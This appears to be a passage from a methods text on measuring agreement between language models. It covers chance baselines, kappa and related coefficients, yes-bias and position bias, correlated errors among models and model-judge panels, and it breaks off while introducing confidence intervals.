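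Recent models differ greatly in how strongly they favor yes or no. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "must". They measured bias as accuracy on questions where yes is correct minus accuracy on questions where no is correct, so a model that always says yes scores 1 and one that always says no scores −1. Scores ranged from −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B to +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, both small models. Only nine models were more than 50 percent accurate on both kinds of question. The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the same models may show less bias when they can reason before answering.

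We can use the published accuracies to calculate how often each model would answer yes if half of the correct answers were yes. The rate is about 92 percent for Qwen3 0.6B and about 87 percent for Gemma 3 1B, so the chance baseline for this pair is 81 percent. Gemma 4 E2B answers yes only about one time in six, so its baseline with Qwen3 0.6B is just over 20 percent. Testing against 50 percent would exaggerate the first pair's agreement and could hide real agreement in the second. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with yes rates of about 38 and 55 percent, the baseline is 49 percent, close to the usual assumption of 50 percent.

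A chance baseline does not stay correct when the wording of the questions changes. Hasan and colleagues wrote some negative questions with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and others with a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?"). Opus answered yes to 10 percent of the first kind and 66 percent of the second, and Sonnet answered yes to 24 and 85 percent. For the same two models and the same logical content, these rates give a chance baseline of 71 percent with the prefix and 61 percent with the separate word.

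Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar sensitivity in five older models. Braun asked questions about legal texts first with two named options, such as whether a clause was valid or void, and then as yes/no questions, such as whether the clause was valid. In English, the models chose the second option 31 to 203 percent more often when it was worded as "no". When asked whether they *disagreed* that the clause was valid, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had originally chosen the second option, even though "no" now meant that the clause was valid. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. The English answer counts imply a chance baseline for agreement between Mistral Small and Gemma 2 27B of 73 percent with named options and 45 percent with yes and no.

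The order of the options can also matter. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose the better of two responses and describes each choice with a preference term, θ, and a position term, β. The log-odds of choosing response 1 (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of response 2) are 2θ + 2β when it comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. A study that uses only one order cannot separate the two terms. With both orders, θ is a quarter of the sum of the two log-odds and β is a quarter of their difference. If the log-odds are 2 when response 1 comes first and −1 when it comes second, θ is 0.25 and β is 0.75, so position affects the log-odds three times as much as preference does. *BayesJudge* reports systematic order effects in the models' judgments on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries.

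Kappa does not necessarily correct for position bias. Suppose two models always pick the first option, and the researcher puts the better response first in half the questions and second in the rest. Each model picks the better response half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50 percent. But if both models see the same order on every question, they agree every time and kappa is 1.

### Models that cannot toss a coin

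Language models are bad at picking at random, even on request. The 50 percent baseline therefore can't be justified by assuming that a model picks at random when it has no view on a question.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 independent runs. Raising the temperature to the maximum had essentially no effect, and seven other models behaved the same way. The rate of "1" answers stayed close to 0 for requested probabilities below 50 percent and jumped to nearly 100 percent above it. Two models that followed the 45 percent instruction would match in 50.5 percent of trials, while two that answered "1" only 2 percent of the time would match in 96 percent.

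The same thing happened with a problem from genetics in which the best strategy was to choose gene A 40 percent of the time. All five models worked out the correct strategy but then almost never chose A.

When the models were asked to choose between two options with equal probability, their choices depended on the words and their order. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" much more often than "moon", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. Almost all the models chose "1" more often than "0". Averaged over 11 pairs of words, Gemini chose one particular word of each pair 75.5 percent of the time when it came first and 62.6 percent when it came second. Two models whose answers reflected only these biases could therefore agree nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the words.

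### Questions that both models get right

Models sometimes agree because they both answer correctly. If two models are each 90 percent accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, discuss a measure called error consistency, which takes its baseline from accuracy instead of answer frequencies. It counts two models as consistent on a question if both are right or both are wrong. For models with accuracies acc₁ and acc₂, the formulas are:

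c_exp = acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁) × (1 − acc₂)

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. For the two models that are 90 percent accurate, c_exp is 0.82. If they agree on 82 percent of yes/no questions, their error consistency is 0, so there is no sign of shared mistakes.

Ordinary kappa can give a very different result for the same data. If half of the correct answers are yes, and each model errs equally often in both directions, each answers yes half the time. The baseline from answer frequencies is then 50 percent, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. Both numbers are correct. The kappa of 0.64 shows that the two models' answers depend on the questions in a similar way, as expected when both are usually right. The error consistency of 0 shows that they agree no more often than their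 accuracy alone predicts. A researcher who wants to claim that two models share a distinctive way of answering needs the accuracy baseline, or questions without an obvious answer.

In the worked example, error consistency depends on which answers are correct. If "yes" is correct for all eight questions, A is 95 percent accurate and B is 90 percent accurate, so error consistency is 0.29, the same as kappa. If "no" is correct for question 8, A's accuracy becomes 92.5 percent and B's becomes 97.5 percent, the chance baseline is just over 90 percent, and error consistency is slightly negative.

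Error consistency has two limitations that Goel and colleagues try to fix. On a multiple-choice question, it treats two different wrong answers as a match. It also ignores how confident the models are. Suppose two models give the options of a two-choice question probabilities of 49 and 51 percent, and 51 and 49 percent. They are nearly identical, but their top answers differ. Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probabilities directly. Its observed agreement is the chance that two answers drawn from the models' probabilities would be the same, averaged over all questions:

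c_obs = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

For the baseline, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA assumes that an unrelated model would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options:

c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

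If two models each assign an average probability of 90 percent to the correct option out of four, the baseline is 0.81 + 0.01 / 3 = 0.813. When there are two options and each model gives a single answer to each question, CAPA equals error consistency. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study how similar different models' mistakes are. Neither measure works for questions about preferences or experiences, because these have no agreed correct answer from which to calculate accuracy.

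### More options and free text

With more than two options, expected agreement is the sum of the probabilities that both models choose each option. If the models choose evenly among three options, it is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or one third. A study with three options therefore needs less agreement to beat chance than a study with two, provided the models spread their choices across all three. If each model chooses the same option 90 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each, the baseline is still 81.5 percent.

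Setting the baseline at 1 divided by the number of options can overstate how far agreement exceeds chance if the list includes options that no model chooses. In the worked example, the researcher could add "unsure" as a third option. If neither model ever chose it, the baseline would fall from 50 to 33 percent even though the answers stayed the same. Artstein and Poesio raise this objection to the coefficient S, whose baseline is an even split over all available options.

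Someone has to sort free-text answers into categories before measuring agreement. A strict coder might count 70 percent of each model's answers as yes, which gives a chance baseline of 58 percent. A lenient coder who also counts "in a sense" and "possibly" as yes might reach 90 percent, which raises the baseline to 82 percent. Observed agreement would probably rise too, and the researcher could easily mistake the effect of the coding for a similarity between the models.

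*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) shows how much the choice of coding can matter. Eight models chose answers to tasks about stereotypes and explained their choices in writing. Three judge models then decided whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. The choice and the explanation were coded differently in 34.2 percent of 7,959 responses, mostly because the choice counted as evidence of bias and the explanation did not. Overall, 61.5 percent of responses counted as evidence of bias when coded by choice, but only 33.3 percent did when coded by explanation. Gan and colleagues stress that these are different measurements and that neither is the truth. For two models that both have either of these rates, the chance baseline would be a little over 50 percent, but a 28-point shift between other rates could change the baseline much more. The judges' coding was also uncertain, matching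 the final human labels 75.9 percent of the time on a sample of difficult responses.

When a coder compares two answers directly and decides whether they match, there are no answer frequencies from which to calculate a baseline. If all the questions call for the same kind of answer, the researcher can mix in pairs of answers to different questions, without telling the coder which pairs are real. The match rate among the mixed-in pairs estimates the baseline, including the effect of the coder's leniency. Berg and colleagues' control conditions served a similar purpose. The models' adjectives were almost as similar in those conditions as in the main one, so the main result was far less remarkable than it would be against a baseline of zero.

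### High agreement with low kappa

Raters can agree on 90 percent of items and still have a kappa of 0.29. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many researchers find it hard to accept. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme case in which two raters classified 125 people. Both said "present" for 118 of them, they disagreed about the other seven, and they never both said "absent". They agreed on 94.4 percent, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that uses the average of the raters' answer frequencies, was −0.03.

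Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, two raters who ignored the items could also agree nearly always, so the real test is agreement on the rare category. Gwet's raters said "absent" seven times in total, and never about the same person.

A more practical complaint about kappa is that its value depends on the mix of items. Bland gives a formula for two observers who are each correct with the same probability on every item. If both are right 95 percent of the time, they agree on 90.5 percent of items regardless of the mix. But kappa is 0.81 if the true answer is yes for half of the items, and only 0.45 if it is yes for 5 percent. Researchers therefore cannot compare kappas from two sets of questions without knowing how balanced the true answers were.

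One proposed remedy is prevalence-adjusted kappa, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1, or 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80 in the worked example. With two options, it equals the coefficient S and the older G-index. But this only rescales the agreement rate. It still assumes a baseline of 50 percent, as the original binomial test did, however often the models choose each option.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess on some items and know the answer to the rest. Chance agreement can occur only where at least one rater guesses, and a guess matches half the time. Nobody can observe which answers are guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from the average yes rate, p, as 4 × p × (1 − p). This estimate is 1 if yes and no are equally common and close to 0 if almost all answers are the same. The chance baseline is half the estimate, or 2 × p × (1 − p). In the worked example p is 0.925, so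 the baseline is only 14 percent and AC1 is 0.88.

| Coefficient | Baseline, 40 trials | Value, 40 trials | Value, 8 majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | 0.86 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

AC1 can be high even when the answers are unrelated. If A and B answered independently and matched in exactly the expected 86 percent of trials, AC1 would still be 0.84. Partly for this reason, Vach and Gerke (2023) conclude that AC1 should not replace kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients are not comparable, so the usual verbal labels for kappa do not apply to AC1.

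Gwet's assumption may suit doctors looking for a rare disease, since a doctor who guessed would probably not say "absent" 97 percent of the time. It suits language models badly, because the models that Yang and Zhang tested gave nearly the same answer every time when they were supposed to choose at random. Lopsided answers are therefore no evidence that a model isn't guessing.

None of the four coefficients can supply information that the questions did not produce. For a small study, the two-by-two table of answers is more useful than any of them, because readers can see how rarely the less common answer occurred and calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

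### When 50 percent is right

A researcher can design a study so that 50 percent is a fair baseline. One way is to write two opposite versions of each question, such as "Is the first argument stronger?" and "Is the second argument stronger?", and score the answers by which argument the model favors. A model that always says yes will then favor each argument about half the time. For questions with listed options, reversing the order of the options similarly offsets position bias.

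The researcher should choose the version or order at random for each model separately. Two models that always say yes will agree on every question if they see the same version, but only half the time if each has its own random version. Agreement well above 50 percent then has to come from the content of the questions, though it may only mean that the questions were easy.

Balanced answers from just one model also make 50 percent the correct baseline for the comparison of answer frequencies. If A says yes to half of the questions, the expected agreement is 50 percent however often B says yes. The researcher can test candidate questions on A beforehand and keep equal numbers that A answered yes and no, but should then collect fresh answers for the study, in case some of the trial answers were flukes.

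Even with the right baseline, agreement above chance is not enough to show that a measurement is reliable. Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen's 1960 paper, "to know merely that κ is beyond chance is trivial", because psychologists usually expect much more of a reliable measurement. In an example from Bland, ten observers watched recordings of families and classified 40 statements as made in the role of an adult, a parent or a child. A version of kappa for many raters was 0.43, more than 19 standard errors above zero, so the observers certainly agreed more than they would have by guessing. But on one statement, four observers chose adult, four chose parent and two chose child.

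## Agreement between models with shared origins

Agreement above chance shows that two models' answers are linked, but not why. Two newspapers that carry the same story do not confirm each other if both copied it from one news agency. Language models from different companies can also share sources, in which case agreement from a second model adds less evidence than agreement from an independent one would.

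### How models come to resemble each other

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers take much of this text from the public internet, so their collections overlap. In post-training, a developer teaches the model to give answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters at different companies reward similar answers, the models learn to answer in similar ways.

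Some models have a more direct connection. A developer can train one model on the answers of another, which is called distillation, or adapt an existing base model (one that has finished only the first stage of training). Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that two Llama models from Meta chose the same wrong option on 97 percent of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Meta had probably built one of them, which can also read images, on a text-only relative of the other.

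Other connections are not public. Kim and colleagues also compared Google's text-unicorn with palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. Both models were wrong on about 3,100 of 14,042 questions, and they chose different wrong options on only about four of these. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so a company's name is a poor guide to where its model came from.

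It is also hard to tell which common source matters most. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as reasons why models from three companies make similar forecasting errors, but does not try to separate their effects. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers and found little variety among them. They suspect the same causes, and possibly distillation.

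The GPT, Claude and Gemini model families probably learned from much the same human writing about consciousness and meditation, even if no company copied from another. This weakens the argument of Berg and colleagues, who considered the models' similar self-descriptions surprising because separate companies had trained them.

### Three explanations of agreement

If models A and B both answer yes to a question in every run, both may have learned the correct answer. They may instead share a bias, such as a misconception common in their training text or a tendency to answer yes. Or the prompt may allow only one natural answer, as with "Is honesty important?", to which almost any model or person would answer yes.

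To find out whether two models agree because both are correct, a researcher needs questions whose answers are known independently of the models. If the models choose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, correctness can't fully explain their agreement. The questions need at least three options, because two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question always give the same answer.

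To test whether the prompt explains the models' agreement, a researcher can reword the question, reorder its options or ask the opposite, while keeping the content the same. If the agreement disappears, the question's form caused it. The researcher can also give the prompt to people, or to a small model that knows little about the subject. If they all give the same answer too, the question probably allows few others. If the models still agree after these changes and their answer contradicts the established one, the most likely explanation is a common bias in what they have learned.

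The form of a question, including the order of its options, can strongly affect a model's answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 48 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in all three orders on only 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35 percent. Both models chose option D about 15 percent of the time, whichever answer was listed there. Two models that share a bias against D will agree somewhat more often for a reason unrelated to their knowledge of science.

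Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, which stayed with those letters when Ali rotated the options. Most of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. In a study of only a few models, one unusual model could have an even larger effect.

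Asking models about both a statement and its opposite can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, whichever one is false. Adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30 to 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the truth.

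### Shared wrong answers

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of wrong answers, using published results from two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
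| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreement was above the random baseline for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. Another 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

The random baseline is probably too low. Exam writers include wrong options that look right, and students who have never met often choose the same one. Some of the excess agreement therefore reflects options that would mislead almost anyone, and the rest reflects what the models have in common. Tieman and Markou use the other 36 models in their study to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question coincide. They count a pair as similar only if it shares more wrong answers than expected from this estimate. This baseline has the opposite weakness, since it removes any mistake that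 all the models share because of their common origins.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate of identical wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. This link was stronger on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points in the rate of identical wrong answers.

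Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used CAPA, their measure of similarity beyond what two models' accuracy would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer, which might be alike because of distillation or further training of one base model. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. Faulty answer keys may contribute too, because more of a very accurate model's "errors" are on questions where the key is wrong.

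This similarity can distort evaluations. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that a strong model improved more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes.

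Ding's smaller comparison involved newer models from two companies. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of these. Shuffling the wrong answers, which preserves each model's preference for certain letters, lowered the match rate from 71 percent to 38 percent (p = 0.005). The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 and weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which had 6 matches in 12 (p = 0.07). The shuffle does not correct for tempting options, and Ding notes that some of the questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong option marked as correct.

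### Nine judges and two effective votes

Researchers often combine several models into a panel, expecting their mistakes to cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two, the judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it chooses the better of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

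On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of items. Kohli recorded each judge's results as a list of 1,000 ones and zeros, with 1 for an error, and calculated the correlation between the lists for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391. The formula for effective sample size, with judges in place of repeated runs, then gives:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18

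The 95 percent confidence interval for the number of effective votes is 2.07 to 2.31. With the same average correlation of 0.391, four judges would have 1.8 effective votes, and the number could not exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges were used. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

To measure how much this lowers accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, at the same rates, but independently. Their majority vote was right on about 94 percent of MNLI items. The real panel was right on 72.0 percent, a gap of 22 percentage points, and hardly did better than its best member, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8 percent. The gaps on the other datasets were 14.0 and 7.6 points. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, but these explained only 6.8 percent of the MNLI gap.

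All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1 percent) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02 percent of the unanimous labels would have been wrong.

Errors were almost as correlated between judges from different model families (0.39 on average) as between judges from the same family (0.44). The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prompt wording, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

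An "error" in this study is a label that differs from the most common human label, so it may not be a mistake. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5 percent of items had that label. The models may apply the word more broadly than the annotators did. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

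By the same calculation, human panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, rather than following the same people from item to item. The comparison also favors humans because their most common label is correct by definition, so the human pool as a whole can never be wrong on an item, as all nine models can. This limits how strongly human errors can correlate, so the true difference may be smaller than the measured one.

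*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a larger panel. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 percent of questions, but a user without an answer key would not know which model to believe.

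### Correlated errors and correlated answers

Kohli calculates effective votes from correlations between errors, but a small agreement study usually measures how often answers match. In the previous section's example of two models that are each 90 percent accurate, kappa was 0.64 even though their errors were unrelated. Using 0.64 in the formula for effective votes would treat agreement that comes from the models' accuracy as a lack of independence.

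If two models say yes to every question, their answers never vary, so the correlation between them can't be calculated. Yet they make exactly the same errors, because both are wrong whenever the correct answer is no. Questions about preferences or experiences have no correct answer, so a study can measure only the correlation between answers, not shared errors.

Spiro's forecasting study, also from May 2026, shows how easily an error correlation can mislead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the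 three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

However, both models' errors contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. Suppose two forecasters pick unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events of which half come true. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04. The shared outcome is the only link between the errors, so their correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than the correlations among the three models' errors. The human figures are a fair comparison only if they come from the same calculation on similar questions.

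A researcher can remove this effect by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Within each group the outcome is constant, so any remaining correlation comes from the forecasts. Spiro's results also include some evidence of a common bias that does not depend on the correlation, because all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. But cautious forecasts close to 50 percent would also produce overestimates if most of the events did not happen.

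### Agreement as evidence of correctness

Correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence, but not worthless. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

share of false statements both accept = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 10 percent of false statements. If their errors are independent, both accept 1 percent of them. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, both accept 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 percent.

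Now suppose that half of all statements are true and that each model also rejects 10 percent of the true ones, with the same correlation. A statement that one model accepts has a 90 percent chance of being true. If a second model also accepts it, the chance rises to 95 percent, so about one in 20 jointly accepted statements is false. If the models' errors were independent, about one in 80 would be false.

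The formula also shows why choosing models from different families may do little to reduce shared errors. If two models each accept 20 percent of false statements, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8 to only 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would lower that share to 4.2 percent.

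Gorbett and colleagues observed a similar pattern in 15 models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another type, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. The models' ordinary answers were less reliable than the probes. On three of the datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, 8 to 37 percent of the statements that a typical pair both accepted were false.

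Ding's main audit, published in July 2026, examined how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. Ding compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59 across the 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

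GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but not the most accurate. It gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of runs on 77 percent of its GPQA results, and 48 percent of these consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. In the worked example, A and B never changed their answers to seven of the eight questions, which is at best weak evidence that those answers are right.

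Agreement within a panel of model judges can also reflect a shared bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges rated how well medical AI systems handled uncertainty. On a sample of 50 items, all four were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same items. Averaging the judges' ratings could not have removed a bias they all shared.

A difference in company or family is an unreliable sign of independence, so Tieman and Markou looked for a better one. Their measure, from September 2026, needs only ordinary text from the models. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well one model's response helped a program compress another's. Responses with a similar structure compress better together. The researchers then shuffled the characters in each response and repeated the calculation to remove the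 similarity due to length and character frequencies.

Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.216 after the researchers accounted for capability and for similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. When the researchers used the measure to choose panels of five models, majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, a modest improvement. A researcher could use the measure to avoid near-duplicates, but not to certify that two models are independent.

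### Where models disagree

Other studies emphasize how often models disagree. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that leading models with more than 60 percent accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. This result is compatible with the finding that models share their mistakes.

If two models are each right on 70 percent of ten-option questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 49 percent of the questions and both wrong on 9 percent. When both are wrong, they will choose the same wrong option about a ninth of the time, so they will agree on about 50 percent of all questions. A disagreement rate of 38 percent is therefore lower than the roughly 50 percent expected from independent errors at this accuracy, even though it looks high.

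Yang and Wang also had eight models score student essays from a trial of a reading program. The program's estimated benefit depended heavily on the model, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35, but all eight estimates were below the 0.44 that the original study obtained from human scores.

The answer scale also affects how much models seem to agree. In Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by a fact-checking company, five leading models with web search rated 997 claims as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. Its headline result was that the models were not unanimous on 63 percent of claims, but pairs of models gave the same verdict 63 percent of the time on average. The furthest-apart verdicts differed by only one step, such as "true" and "mostly true", on 40 percent of claims. One model answered "true" and another "false" on only 3 percent.

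Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. The version Lenz used gives partial credit for verdicts that are close together. The study has no established answers to check the verdicts against, so it cannot show which were right. Some of the agreement may also come from the models finding the same web pages.

Moral questions can produce even less agreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Alpha between pairs of models ranged from −0.64 to 0.33. Alpha between repeated runs of the same model was higher, from 0.37 to 0.89, so randomness between runs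 does not explain most of the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in how often the models used each of the five verdicts. Claude Haiku blamed only the other person in 87 percent of cases, while Llama 2 did so in 1 percent and blamed only the writer in 79 percent. At these rates, the two could have agreed on at most 14 percent of the dilemmas, even if they ranked every writer's behavior in the same order. These were early models, several of them small, and newer ones may use the verdicts more similarly.

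A researcher could therefore find either high or low agreement among the same models. Yes/no questions about well-known facts would produce high agreement, especially if the researcher reported the average over pairs, while contested claims rated on a five-step scale would produce low agreement, especially if only unanimous verdicts counted. The eight yes/no questions in the worked example show how A and B respond to that type of question, not how similar they are overall.

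### Generalizing from three or four models

Asking more questions does not make up for testing few models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 items about the world's writing systems. On 172 items, all four gave the same wrong answer. This is good evidence that these four models share some mistakes, and the researchers can examine which ones. Testing the same models on another 3,000 items would not show whether a fifth model also makes these mistakes.

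If a researcher picks four models at random and all four have some trait, half of all models could still lack it. If only 47 percent of models had the trait, all four would have it about 5 percent of the time. With three models, the same would be true if only 37 percent had it. Real samples are weaker evidence, because researchers choose well-known models instead of drawing at random, and because models with a common origin are likely to share the trait.

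Comparing models in pairs makes the sample look larger than it is. Four models form six pairs, but each model belongs to three of them, so one unusual model affects half of the results. Tieman and Markou based their uncertainty estimates on their 38 models rather than the 703 pairs those models formed. Models may also fall into groups. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four model judges tried to identify the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong. They split into two groups, one tending to choose early steps and the other late steps. The study concludes that the judges provided two sets of biases instead of four independent opinions, and that agreement within a group overstates reliability.

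It is also unclear which models the general term "AI systems" covers. Kim and colleagues mention a single leaderboard with over 2,000 models, many adapted from the same few base models. If the claim is about the chatbots that most people use, three or four models may cover most of them, and the researcher hardly needs to generalize. The claim then has to name versions and dates, since it may stop being true when companies release new models.

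Some general conclusions need only a few models. One clear exception disproves the claim that all models give a certain answer, and two models from different companies can show that a trait is not unique to one company. A few well-chosen models can also help explain an agreement. If A and B were available both before and after post-training, the researcher could ask all four versions the same questions, in a format the base models can handle. If the two base models already agreed, their training text would be the more likely source of the agreement. If the models agreed only after post-training, the researcher would look for the cause in post-training.

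## Confidence intervals and sample size for a few dozen trials

The eight questions in the worked example are a small sample of the questions the researcher could have asked, and another eight might have given a different agreement rate. A confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the data, is more useful than a single p-value because readers can compare it with any baseline, including one the researcher never tested.

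### Four kinds of interval

The best-known method is the normal approximation. It starts from the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's agreement rate typically falls from the true rate, and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate p:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

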